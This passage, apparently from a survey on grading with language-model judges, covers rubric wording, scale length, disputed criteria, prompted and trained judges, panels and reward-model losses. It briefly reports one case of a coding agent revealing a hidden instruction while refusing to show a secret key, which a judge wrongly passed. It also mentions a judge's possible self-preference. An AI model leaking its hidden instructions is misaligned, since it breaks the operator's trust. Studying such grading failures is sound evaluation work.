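It is less clear how many examples a judge needs. The original instructions for the ASAP essays contain 10 to 18 examples. Cutting these to three lowered GPT-4o's agreement on the overall score from 0.437 to 0.387 for the argumentative essay, but raised it from 0.629 to 0.644 for the second essay about a text. Of the two, only the argumentative essay had examples that explained their scores, so the explanations may matter more than the number of examples.

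Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, compared short examples written by people with longer text written by a model. Their benchmark tests AI agents that search the web and write long reports, and it has 101 prompts with 2,593 criteria written by people. Nine annotators graded the reports of three agents, and the researchers compared a judge's verdicts with theirs. The measure was macro F1. For each verdict, F1 is

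F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the judge's uses of that verdict that were right, and R is the share of the true cases that it found. Macro F1 is the average over the possible verdicts. The table gives the results for met-or-not verdicts.

| Agent that wrote the reports | Criterion alone | With short examples | Expanded by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.508 |
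| Gemini | 0.733 | 0.760 | 0.564 |
| OpenAI | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.528 |

Adding short examples, a few words in brackets after the criterion, raised agreement by 1 to 3 points. When a model rewrote the criteria with added qualifiers and examples, agreement fell by 19 to 22 points, to nearly the level that guessing would give. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the extra text changed the meaning and emphasis of the criteria. If so, the judge was scoring against requirements that the human graders never applied.

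A model's rewrite can also leave agreement almost unchanged. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the rubrics of three benchmarks once and told it not to add anything new to what they measured. Agreement with people changed by less than 0.01 on each benchmark. The two studies used different models and different instructions, so it's unclear which explains their different results. Neither found a clear gain from a model's rewrite, and one found a large loss.

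### The length of the scale

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six models score 150 items on three scales. The items came from six benchmarks, with tasks ranging from comparing the meaning of two sentences to rating open-ended answers. The table compares the students' average scores with the models'.

| Scale | ICC between people and models | Mean absolute error, as a share of the scale |
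|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.111 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.122 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.115 |

Li and colleagues recommend the 0–5 scale, but its advantage is small and doesn't hold on every benchmark. The 0–10 scale did best on MT-Bench, with an ICC of 0.570 against 0.517 for 0–5, and the 0–100 scale did best on sentence similarity. With only 25 items per benchmark, differences of this size could be due to chance.

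Some of the weakness of the 0–10 scale also came from the human raters. When the scale changed from 0–5 to 0–10, the six male raters' ICC with one another fell from 0.904 to 0.836, and their ICC with the models fell from 0.839 to 0.751. The six female raters agreed with one another equally well on both scales, and their ICC with the models fell only from 0.831 to 0.805. With so few raters, this difference is more likely to reflect individual habits than gender, and results from another twelve people might favour a different scale.

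A judge's scores on different scales aren't interchangeable, even after rescaling. When the researchers compared each model's scores on one scale with its own scores on the others, the average ICC was 0.96 for moral choices but only 0.74 for MT-Bench. A team that switches from a ten-point to a five-point scale therefore can't halve its old scores and compare them with the new ones.

### The number of levels

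Raters in that experiment could give fractional scores such as 3.7, so it compared scales with different ranges, not different numbers of levels. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of labels. Qwen 2.5 72B graded students' short science answers against a reference answer, choosing from two, three or five labels. Accuracy fell from 76% with two labels to 57% with five, and kappa fell from 0.51 to 0.34.

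The five labels are categories, such as "contradictory" and "irrelevant", rather than steps on a scale, so the judge had to decide what kind of mistake a student had made as well as how good the answer was. It often marked irrelevant answers as partially correct, which suggests that it struggled with the categories themselves. The study tested only this judge, which is now old.

Sharma and colleagues used a three-level scale: satisfied, partially satisfied and not satisfied. The judges' macro F1 was between 0.53 and 0.57 with all three levels, and between 0.72 and 0.76 when the researchers counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without separating the agents better. The three agents ranked in the same order with two levels as with three.

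Exact agreement nearly always falls when a criterion has more levels, even if the raters' scores are just as close. Suppose two raters judge how fully a response explains something, on a scale from 0 to 1, and their impressions differ by 0.05. Assume also that all degrees of quality are equally common and the levels are equally wide. With a met-or-not criterion, the raters disagree only when the boundary at 0.5 falls between their impressions, which happens about 5% of the time. With five levels there are four boundaries, so they disagree about 20% of the time.

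Each disagreement matters less with five levels, however. It costs a quarter of the criterion's points, while a met-or-not disagreement costs all of them. In general, with *L* levels and impressions that differ by a small amount *d*, the average gap between the two scores is

(L − 1)d × 1/(L − 1) = d,

so it doesn't depend on the number of levels. Five levels also follow the true quality more closely, with a typical rounding error of 0.09 instead of 0.29. Accuracy and macro F1 count every miss equally, so they show the cost of extra levels but not the benefit.

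The benefit depends on how well the rubric describes the levels. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, judges came closest to human raters where a level described something visible in the text. They did worse where a level's meaning seemed to depend on something only the raters knew, such as how a typical language learner writes. If a rubric writer can't say what in the text separates a 3 from a 4, the two levels should probably be merged.

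When graders mark each criterion as either met or not met, they have to round partly met criteria up or down. These rounding errors matter less in a long rubric because they partly cancel across criteria, so met-or-not grading works better for a list of 30 small requirements than for a rubric with three broad ones.

### Clarifying criteria that judges dispute

Disagreement between raters can show where a rubric is incomplete. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners and 26 models graded 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam. Under the official grading rules, a correct conclusion earns 7 or 8 points out of 10 with good reasoning, and at most 1 point with unusable reasoning. The rules leave unclear which score applies when a candidate reaches the right conclusion without citing the section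 of law that decides the case.

On the ten answers that didn't raise this problem, the examiners and a panel of three leading models each had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75. On the other five, the examiners' alpha fell to −0.34. For the answers with the missing citation, two examiners gave 6 to 8 points and the third gave 1 or 2. Of the 26 models, 22 scored in or near the majority's range, and none consistently took the stricter view, but this doesn't show that the stricter examiner was wrong. A clearer rule would remove the disagreement, though someone has to decide what the rule should be.

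Han and Kim tested what happens when a model makes that decision. Five judges from three companies first graded a fifth of the items in each of three benchmarks, giving a verdict on every clause of the rubric. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the clauses on which pairs of judges differed most often, changing at most half of each rubric and no more than five clauses. It was given responses on which the judges had disagreed, along with the judges' reasons. Some clauses also gained examples of a pass and a fail. The procedure used no human scores. The researchers fixed their hypotheses, measures and tests before the judges graded the remaining items, so they could not choose whichever analysis looked best.

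The experiment also needed a control, because adding words and examples to almost any clause might raise agreement. Han and Kim therefore had the same model rewrite, in the same way, an equal number of clauses chosen at random from those not selected. Rewriting the disputed clauses should raise agreement more than rewriting the random ones if disagreement shows which clauses need work, and by a similar amount if any edit helps.

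The results for SummEval, a set of news summaries with expert ratings, were as follows.

| Rubric | Agreement among judges (alpha) | Agreement with experts (Kendall's τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Original, split into clauses | 0.556 | 0.480 |
| Disputed clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Random other clauses rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

Rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement among judges by 0.069 (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092) over the original rubric and by 0.074 over rewriting randomly chosen clauses as a control. Extra examples can't explain the gain, because the random clauses got more of them. So disagreement identified the clauses that the judges read differently.

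The judges' agreement with the experts did not improve. It changed by −0.007, with an interval from −0.037 to 0.021, so a small gain or loss remains possible. In all three benchmarks, agreement with people was slightly higher when the model rewrote random clauses than when it rewrote disputed ones, though each difference could be chance. Rewriting disputed clauses probably didn't help because an ambiguous clause has several readings, and the judges' disagreement doesn't show which one the human raters used. The model picks one reading when it rewrites the clause, and the judges then agree on that reading whether or not the raters used it.

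Neither of the other two benchmarks showed a clear gain even in agreement among judges. In HealthBench, the edits affected only 5 of the 34 shared criteria, which covered 15% of the verdicts. In USR, a set of chatbot conversations, alpha rose by 0.027, less than the 0.05 that Han and Kim had set in advance as the smallest effect worth counting. The editor and three of the five judges were Claude models, so agreement on SummEval might have risen less with a more varied panel.

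A double negative in one HealthBench criterion led to a grading error. A response meets the criterion only if it does *not* ask the user follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded a response made up entirely of such questions. Its explanation was that the response should fail, but it marked the criterion as met. A rubric writer could avoid this by wording the criterion as "asks the user follow-up questions" and giving it negative points.

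*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a program given only the rubric text, without the response, predicted judges' verdicts better than chance. Some requirements are harder to meet than others, so even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the rubric. The result alone therefore doesn't show that judges react to phrasing instead of content.

### Discarding criteria that judges dispute

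Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, remove disputed criteria instead of rewriting them. If judges have applied a criterion to *n* responses and all agreed on *a* of them, its score is

(a + 1) / (n + 2),

and the strictest version of the filter drops every criterion that scores below 0.80. A criterion with full agreement on 13 of 15 responses scores 0.82 and stays, while one with 12 of 15 scores 0.76 and goes.

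This is less strict than an earlier method that required all judges to agree on every response. If three judges each make independent errors on a criterion 5% of the time, the chance that they all agree on one response is 0.95³ + 0.05³, or about 0.86, and the chance that they agree on all 15 responses is only about 0.10. The earlier method would therefore discard about nine out of ten such criteria, even though each judge is right 95% of the time.

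On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks, the filter raised kappa with human verdicts from 0.604 to 0.743. This seemingly better result isn't comparable to Han and Kim's, because they measured agreement on the whole rubric. Chen and colleagues measured it only on the criteria the filter kept, and removing hard criteria raises average agreement. On two sets of financial tasks, the filter kept only 286 of 624 criteria in one set and 81 of 195 in the other.

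A discarded criterion may have been important. In the cold example, the two raters disagreed only about whether the response encouraged the use of leftover antibiotics. If that criterion were dropped, both would score the response 7 out of 10, but its most dangerous advice would no longer affect the score.

Agreement among judges also poorly predicted agreement with people on JudgmentBench. Across criteria, the correlation between the filter's score and agreement with the human verdicts was 0.127. The correlation was 0.56 to 0.59 on the financial tasks, but a model supplied the "correct" verdicts there. The judges were also more lenient than people. They marked 56% to 63% of criteria as met, while people marked 47%, and filtering didn't fully correct this.

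The method needs at least three judges. With two, it can only measure how often that pair agrees. It gave no further gain on HealthBench, where Chen and colleagues had only two judges.

### Which choices carry over to other tasks

Including a reference answer when a question has one right answer is the best-supported choice. Asking about one criterion at a time is also usually safer, especially with small judge models or long records of an agent's work. Short examples written by people helped in both studies that tested them, but the gains were modest and Llama sometimes did worse. The evidence against letting a model expand criteria freely comes from one experiment, but agreement fell so much that any expanded rubric needs checking against human scores.

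Whether to use one overall score or several criteria depends on the task, the judge and how the criteria are combined. The best number of score levels depends on whether the rubric's writer can describe each one and whether the user needs partial credit. A 0–5 scale is a reasonable default, but its advantage is too small and uneven to justify replacing a scale already in use.

The quality being scored can affect agreement more than any of these choices. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five LLM judges and three people scored the same answers to questions about culture. On task quality, the correlation between the judges and the people was 88% of the correlation among the people. On two more subjective qualities, it was 58% and 66%.

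A team can check a design choice on its own task by grading the same responses under both versions of the rubric and comparing each set of grades with human scores. A small test will reveal only large effects. Even with 1,280 scores on SummEval, Han and Kim had a margin of error of about 0.03 on the change in agreement with experts. That margin is small enough to detect a loss like the one from model-written expansion, but too large to detect a gain as small as the one from adding short examples.

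## Grading with a prompted model

The quickest way to build a judge is to write instructions for an existing language model, without training it on human scores. The designer decides what input the judge gets, what it must output, and how many verdicts to collect on each criterion.

### Instructions and output

A request to a judge usually contains the task, the response, one criterion and some rules for applying it. For example, under the prompt in *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, the judge has to decide only whether the response does what the criterion describes, not whether that is a good idea. If a criterion contains several checks, the response must pass all of them. If it lists examples after "such as", one of them is enough. Without these rules, two judges could easily read the same criterion differently.

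Negative criteria need care. In this prompt, "yes" always means that the fault is present, and a separate program turns the answer into a pass or a fail. But one sample criterion states that the new code does *not* use a risky feature, so the judge has to answer "yes" if the code does use it. The judge could then make the same mistake that Claude Haiku 4.5 made on HealthBench's double negative.

The judge answers in a fixed format so that a program can read the verdict. Some outputs are still unusable, as in Zhu's experiment with science questions. Rao and Callison-Burch's Autorubric software also requires the judge to explain its verdict in one or two sentences that cite evidence from the response. The explanation helps a person check a disputed score, although it may not be the real reason for the verdict.

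Autorubric's third verdict, "cannot assess", is for when the judge lacks the evidence it needs. For example, a judge that sees only a coding agent's final message can't tell whether the agent ran the tests. If it had to answer "met" or "not met", it would guess, and the guess would look the same as a verdict based on evidence. When a criterion has levels, the software shuffles them because some judges favour options in certain positions. Each level keeps its point value.

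A language model writes its output in order, so an explanation can influence the verdict only if it comes first. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two judges that checked whether responses followed instructions. It also compared grading all the criteria in one call with grading each criterion separately. The table shows balanced accuracy in percent.

| Judge | Whole list, verdicts only | Whole list, reasons first | One criterion, verdict only | One criterion, reasons first |
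|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 61.0 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.4 | 70.4 | 75.5 | 82.2 |

Having the model give reasons before grading added 7 to 9 points, and grading each criterion in a separate call added 7 to 12. But Pan and colleagues built the benchmark in a way that favoured both choices. They first had four models grade whole lists of criteria, and kept only the criteria on which those models disagreed. The correct labels then came from models that considered one criterion at a time and gave reasons. The gains are probably smaller on ordinary criteria.

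A second test avoids this selection. Three judges graded one model's responses to a full set of instructions. When the judges graded the whole list of criteria at once without giving reasons, the model's score ranged from 55% to 80% depending on the judge. When they graded each criterion separately and gave reasons, it ranged from 62% to 74%. The second method made the judges agree more, but the test had no human labels, so it can't show whether they were also more accurate.

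Many current models reason before answering, so it probably matters less whether they write the verdict or the justification first. The SWE Atlas format, for instance, puts the verdict first.

### Temperature and repeated calls

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word. At zero, the model always takes the most probable one, so it usually gives the same verdict each time. This consistency doesn't mean the judge is more certain. If the judge gives "met" a probability of 55%, it will answer "met" every time, just as it would at 99%. An expected score, which weights each possible score by its probability, would preserve that difference.

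Some models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, don't allow a temperature of zero. Luna's temperature is fixed at 1, and when Rao and Callison-Burch ran it twice on the same 82 items, it gave the same verdict on 71. Claude Opus 4.5 was much more consistent in a different test. Raghavendra and colleagues had it grade 30 answers five times each, and all five verdicts matched on 99.2% of 510 criteria.

When a model's verdicts vary, the designer can ask it several times and take the majority verdict. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* tested this on part of RuVerBench, its collection of 2,458 verdicts on research reports and the work of coding agents. Accuracy rose with the first three to five votes and then barely changed. The gain was larger for coding, where single verdicts were less stable.

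A made-up example shows why the gain from more votes levels off. Suppose a judge has a 95% chance of being right on 80% of criteria, a 60% chance on another 10%, and a 20% chance on the last 10%. On average, a single call is right 84% of the time, a majority vote of three 86.9%, and a majority vote of five 87.3%. As the number of votes grows, the figure approaches 90%, because the majority becomes almost always right on the first two groups and almost always wrong on the third.

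### What each part of the procedure adds

Rao and Callison-Burch measured the effect of Autorubric's safeguards by removing them. Three judges graded 80 chatbot conversations on six criteria, such as factual accuracy and naturalness. The full set-up shuffled the options and included three scored examples. The table shows the accuracy of the full set-up and how many percentage points accuracy changed when the researchers altered it.

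| Set-up | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 nano | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set-up | 60.4% | 51.0% | 19.4% |
| Options in fixed order | −0.4 | −4.3 | +4.6 |
| No scored examples | −0.6 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Several calls to the same judge, combined | up to +1.1 | −2.0 to −4.1 | +2.1 to +5.4 |
| No safeguards | −3.1 | −2.7 | −0.2 |

The choice of model mattered far more than any safeguard. Llama's verdicts had a kappa of about zero, which means chance-level agreement, so its gains are improvements from that level. Each set-up ran only once, so differences of a point or two could easily be due to chance. A language model wrote both the conversations and the reference labels, so the percentages measure agreement with that model more than with people.

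On the human-graded chemistry answers, five scored examples raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%. They corrected 54 verdicts and spoiled 32.

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more elaborate, three-stage procedure. First, a model turns the human rubric into a checklist that stays fixed for every response. Otherwise, the judge might interpret the rubric differently each time.

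In the second stage, the judge marks each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and cites evidence from the response. A program checks that the evidence follows the rules for that item, for example that a quotation really appears in the text. If the marks for a quality's *n* items are d₁ to dₙ, the response earns

Σ dⱼ / 2n

of the available range. Marks of 2, 1, 2 and 0 give 5/8, which on a scale from 1 to 6 is 4.1, or 4 after rounding.

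The third stage uses 200 human scores. A regression combines the judge's results into one score, and a final step matches the spread of the predicted scores to that of the human scores.

Hong and colleagues compared this method with asking for a single overall score, and also tested it with parts removed in turn. The table shows how closely scores from GPT-4o mini, now an old model, agreed with human scores, measured by quadratically weighted kappa.

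| Method | School essays | Summaries | Learners' essays | Text written from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.458 | 0.328 | 0.240 | 0.492 |
| Overall score, adjusted with 200 human scores | 0.541 | 0.366 | 0.345 | 0.561 |
| Full method | 0.708 | 0.398 | 0.529 | 0.614 |
| No fixed checklist | 0.677 | 0.341 | 0.506 | 0.548 |
| No evidence required | 0.683 | 0.374 | 0.509 | 0.561 |
| No matching of the spread | 0.657 | 0.340 | 0.491 | 0.504 |

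Requiring evidence added 0.02 to 0.05, with gains on all four datasets, but the standard errors were about as large as the gains. Fixing the checklist added slightly more, and matching the spread added the most, though these last two were practically tied on summaries.

None of these removals explains the large advantage on the two sets of essays. On school essays, the full method beat the adjusted overall score by 0.17, but removing any one part cut the result by at most 0.05. All the reduced versions kept the regression on several separate results, while the adjusted overall score gave the regression only one number. I think learned weights explain much of the advantage, but no version of the experiment tested them alone.

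A program can confirm that a quotation appears in the response, but not that it supports the verdict. In one RuVerBench case, a coding agent correctly refused to show a user a secret key, but justified the refusal by revealing a hidden instruction. The criterion was that the agent keep its instructions hidden. The judge pointed to the refusal, which was real, and marked the criterion as met. Quotations are also little help when a response fails a criterion because something is missing, since there is nothing to quote.

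### How accurately judges decide single criteria

Four recent benchmarks compare judges' verdicts on single criteria with a ground truth: RuVerBench, RubricEval, SWE Atlas and *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which covers open-ended questions about Chinese law. The table gives lengths in tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads.

| Benchmark | What the judge reads | Source of the ground truth | Result |
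|---|---|---|---|
| RuVerBench, research | Reports of about 7,100 tokens | People | Best judge: 94.7% balanced accuracy |
| RuVerBench, coding | Records of about 49,400 tokens | People | Best judge: 89.4% balanced accuracy |
| RubricEval, easy | Responses to instructions | Models | Best judge: 89.9% balanced accuracy |
| RubricEval, hard | Responses to instructions | Models | Best judge: 84.8% balanced accuracy |
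| SWE Atlas | Coding agents' work | People | Three judges: kappa of 0.78 to 0.88 |
| LexRubric | Legal answers | Lawyers | One judge: 79.4% agreement, kappa of 0.59 |

The best judge models on RuVerBench did about as well as people. Two groups of people labelled every case, and a further check settled their disagreements. Measured against the final labels, people scored 94.5% on research and 90.5% on coding. This comparison favours people, because wherever the two groups agreed, their verdict became the final label.

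Results differ between benchmarks partly because the benchmarks select criteria differently. RuVerBench removed criteria that were subjective, combined several conditions or needed missing information. Raghavendra and colleagues dropped any criterion that at least two of three experts called invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. RubricEval, by contrast, kept only criteria on which its judges had disagreed. GPT-4o scored 84.4% on RubricEval's easy part and 56.0% on its hard part, where guessing would give 50%.

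RubricEval's labels are also less certain. People who checked 160 of them agreed with 85%. If the other 15% are wrong, a perfect judge would score only about 85%. OpenAI's o3 came first on the hard part with 84.8%, but it was one of the two models that set the labels there, so its score partly measures agreement with itself.

Long records seem harder to judge, especially for smaller models. Qwen3.5-27B fell from 89.8% on RuVerBench's research reports to 74.0% on its coding records, while GPT-5.4 fell only from 91.4% to 89.4%. Length may not be the only cause, because coding records also contain failed attempts and later repairs, and the judge has to work out which actions still count.

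LexRubric's lower figure may reflect the difficulty of grading legal answers, since the judge often has to decide whether differently worded reasoning makes the same legal point. Its judge, Qwen3.6-27B, is also fairly small. The wording of the criteria is a less obvious explanation, because lawyers wrote each one to test a single requirement with a yes-or-no answer, much as in SWE Atlas. The more often the lawyers disagreed among themselves, the less of the 21% disagreement can be attributed to the judge's errors.

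Errors on individual criteria partly cancel when researchers compare whole models. Chen and colleagues had three lawyers grade six models' answers to 50 of the questions. The judge and a lawyer ranked 90% of model pairs in the same order, though they agreed on only 79% of individual verdicts. This canceling doesn't help a developer who wants to know which criteria a model fails, or who uses each verdict as a training reward.

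Judges on RuVerBench mostly erred by accepting partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion or by adding requirements that the criterion didn't contain. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict with coding records and too permissive with research reports. Telling judges to be stricter therefore had mixed effects. On coding records, the instruction raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2.

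A short program can replace the judge for some criteria. For example, it can often check the order of items exactly, while GPT-4o was right on only 61% of RubricEval's criteria about order.

### Small decision models

Jev, the fast classifier described earlier, is a decision model, which gives a probability for each permitted answer. In September and October 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch compared Jev and a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All five judged the same 5,003 items from nine human-scored datasets.

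Jev graded everything in 29 seconds for about six cents. The language models, called once per criterion, cost 29 to 325 times as much and took at least 14 minutes. Across 27 comparisons on single datasets, Jev was significantly more accurate than a language model in four and significantly less accurate in four. The corresponding counts for the Decider were eight and five. Lin's experiment had shown that cheap judges can match expensive ones when they have a reference answer, and these results extend the pattern to datasets without one.

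However, matching a language model is sometimes a low standard. On essays by learners of English, the three language models gave the human score 14% to 30% of the time and Jev 13%, while a single human rater matched the other raters 51% of the time. Jev and the language models all scored the essays much too harshly. On a set of assistant replies, giving every reply the same score would have been right 60% of the time, more often than Jev or any of the language models.

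The Decider did much better on the learners' essays, at 47% to 51% depending on how the researchers posed the question. It also reached 63% on the assistant replies, but its training data included human scores from that dataset.

Since decision models output a confidence score, they could handle easy cases and pass uncertain ones to a language model. This arrangement, called a cascade, mainly saved money. With Jev as the first judge, it matched the best language model for less than half the cost on seven of the nine datasets. But it never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when the researchers chose the confidence threshold using the test data.

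A cascade improves accuracy only if the second judge is right where the first is wrong. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's most confident errors, as described earlier. They also repeated 86.5% of the Decider's, compared with about 48% if the errors had been independent.

### Repeatability, consensus and agreement with people

A judge can agree with itself, with other judges or with people, and papers often report one of these as if it showed the others. Raghavendra and colleagues measured all three. Kappa averaged 0.98 between repeated runs of one judge, and ranged from 0.74 to 0.84 between pairs of judges from different companies and from 0.78 to 0.88 between judges and people. Agreement with people was about as high as agreement among judges. The small differences between those two ranges mean little, because the three tests used different samples and partly different models.

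*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, the June 2026 study of questions about culture mentioned earlier, found a different pattern. Its five judges and three people scored 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between pairs of raters.

| Quality | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Hallucinations (made-up content) | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
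| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |

On the last two qualities, judges agreed with one another about as well as people did, but they agreed much less with people. A researcher with only the judges' scores could not detect this. The gap was smallest for task quality, where the judge could check whether an answer met stated requirements.

The same pattern appeared more strongly in a set of health questions. When 14 judges chose the better of two answers, their average kappa was 0.445 with one another but 0.128 with people. But here the researchers had merged the human labels into one set, so they couldn't measure how well people agreed with one another.

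The word "geometry" refers to treating each rater's scores as an arrow with one coordinate per response. After subtracting each rater's mean, the angle θ between two arrows satisfies

cos θ = r,

where *r* is Pearson's correlation. An angle of 0° means perfect correlation and 90° means none. For a single quality, the angle therefore contains the same information as the correlation.

To compare judges fairly with people, the researchers set one person aside, averaged the other two, and compared both the judge and the person set aside with that average. For task quality, judges averaged 60.7° and people 56.4°, and the best judge, at 55.3°, did slightly better than the people. For linguistic acceptability, judges averaged 75.4° and people 64.4°. If the researchers had compared judges with the average of all three people, but people only with each other, the judges would have seemed better on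 task quality.

### When a panel helps

A panel of different models is supposed to cancel out each model's peculiarities. Autorubric sends every criterion to every judge, so three judges and 12 criteria take 36 calls. It can then combine the verdicts by taking a majority vote, giving some judges more weight, requiring unanimity, or counting a criterion as met if any judge says so. The last option may suit a criterion that describes a dangerous fault the user must not miss.

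The benefit depends on how much the judges' errors overlap. Suppose that all judges' scores have the same spread, that any two judges correlate at r_J, and that each judge correlates with a person at r_P. The average of *k* judges has a variance of (1 + (k − 1)r_J)/k, taking one judge's variance as 1, so its correlation with the person is

r_P × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)r_J)).

As *k* grows, this approaches r_P/√r_J. Applying the formula to the correlations in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* gives the following estimates.

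| Quality | Five judges and a person | Unlimited judges and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

A panel of five judges should predict a person's score for task quality better than another person would, but no panel, however large, would do so for linguistic acceptability. The paper also reports that panels converge on what the judges have in common rather than on what people value.

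A panel of models usually counts as able to replace a human rater if it agrees with people at least as well as one more person does. By these estimates, a panel of eight judges would just pass this test on hallucinations. But a panel can pass even if all its judges share a bias, because their average score contains less random error than one person's score. An unlimited panel of people would reach 0.60 on hallucinations, against 0.40 for the judges. Passing the test can therefore justify replacing one rater with a panel of models, but not replacing all the raters.

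Direct tests of panels have been disappointing. In Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison, no panel was significantly more accurate than its best member. In their earlier test of Autorubric, a panel of Gemini, GPT and Llama was right 57.1% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Gemini alone, because the two weaker judges could outvote it. But the panel's total scores were slightly closer to the reference scores.

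Panels of equally strong judges may do better on concrete criteria. On RuVerBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 shared on average only 16% of their errors on research reports and 21% on coding records. A majority vote would correct many of the errors that only one of them made. The errors still weren't independent. If these figures are the share of two judges' combined errors that both made, independent judges with the same accuracy would have shared only about 4% and 7%. RuVerBench tested voting with repeated calls to a single model, so it doesn't show how much a mixed panel would gain.

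### Self-preference

A judge may favour text that it or a related model wrote. The 2023 study that popularized GPT-4 as a judge reported this bias, as Rao and Callison-Burch note. Grading against specific criteria should be less prone to it than asking which answer is better overall.

Some recent results fit that expectation. Rao and Callison-Burch had two models grade research agents from Google and OpenAI against experts' criteria. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored Google's agent 0.04 higher than OpenAI's on a scale from 0 to 1, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored it 0.07 higher. In LexRubric, judges from four developers ranked 18 models almost identically, although each developer had at least one model in the ranking. A small bias could still change the order of the top two models, which were only 0.09 percentage points apart.

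In another experiment, Rao and Callison-Burch used Gemini 3 Flash's grades as feedback to improve an agent's instructions for reviewing scientific papers. Gemini then gave the resulting reviews 0.85, compared with 0.82 for reviews written under an expert's instructions. When GPT-5.4 mini graded a fresh set of reviews, those written under the revised instructions scored 0.74 and those under the expert's scored 0.78. The differences are small enough to be chance, but they could also mean that the revision partly adapted the instructions to Gemini's preferences.

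## Training a model to predict scores

A prompted judge model infers what a score of 4 means from the rubric and perhaps a few examples. A developer with thousands of scored responses can instead train a model to predict the scores.

### Reward models

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by replacing the part that chooses the next word, so that it outputs a single number instead. By the end of the response, the model has computed a long list of numbers, *h*, that represents what it has read. A small added layer, called a head, turns this list into a score:

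r = w·h + b.

Training adjusts the weights *w*, the constant *b* and usually the rest of the model too. If raters have given each response a score *y*, the training penalty, or loss, can be the squared error:

L = (r − y)².

This is a regression head. If raters have only said which of two responses is better, there is no *y* to compare with. Developers then use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden quality *r*, and that the chance of a rater preferring A to B is

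P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Training makes the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimizing

L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

If the two responses have equal scores, the model gives the rater's choice a 50% chance and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores two points higher, the chance is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13.

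This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it. Bradley–Terry scores therefore have no fixed zero, and a response to one prompt can score higher than a response to a different prompt without being better.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared the two losses on the same prompts and responses. Annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose the better response in each pair and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-70B on each kind of data and tested it on RewardBench, which measures how often a model gives the better of two responses the higher score.

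| Training | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five qualities | 92.4% |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0% |
| Bradley–Terry, standard loss | 91.5% |
| Bradley–Terry, loss multiplied by strength of preference | 92.7% |
| The same, starting from the helpfulness regression model | 93.7% |

The best regression model and the best preference model trained from scratch performed about equally well. Multiplying the loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference improved results, probably because the standard loss gives "slightly better" and "much better" the same weight.

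The combined model's lead is harder to interpret because the model learned from both the ratings and the preferences, so its advantage may come from the extra data. The preferences did add information that the ratings lacked, since annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of cases where both had the same helpfulness rating. But the gain of 0.7 points could also be chance, because RewardBench has only 2,985 pairs, which gives each accuracy a margin of error of about a percentage point.

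*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with 40 smaller models, none much above 10 billion parameters. Regression did better on 37 of them, and its average lead across all 40 was 13 percentage points.

The preference models' low scores suggest that their training often failed. Fourteen of them were right less than 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Ahrabian and colleagues report that Bradley–Terry training was unstable and prone to overfitting, or learning the training examples too closely to do well on new ones. A rating on five qualities also contains more information than a choice between two responses, and the preference data had only about 7,000 pairs. The regression models also went through their data twice, while the preference models went through theirs once. The researchers chose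 the weights for the five predicted qualities by testing them on preference data, so the regression models benefited from both ratings and preferences.

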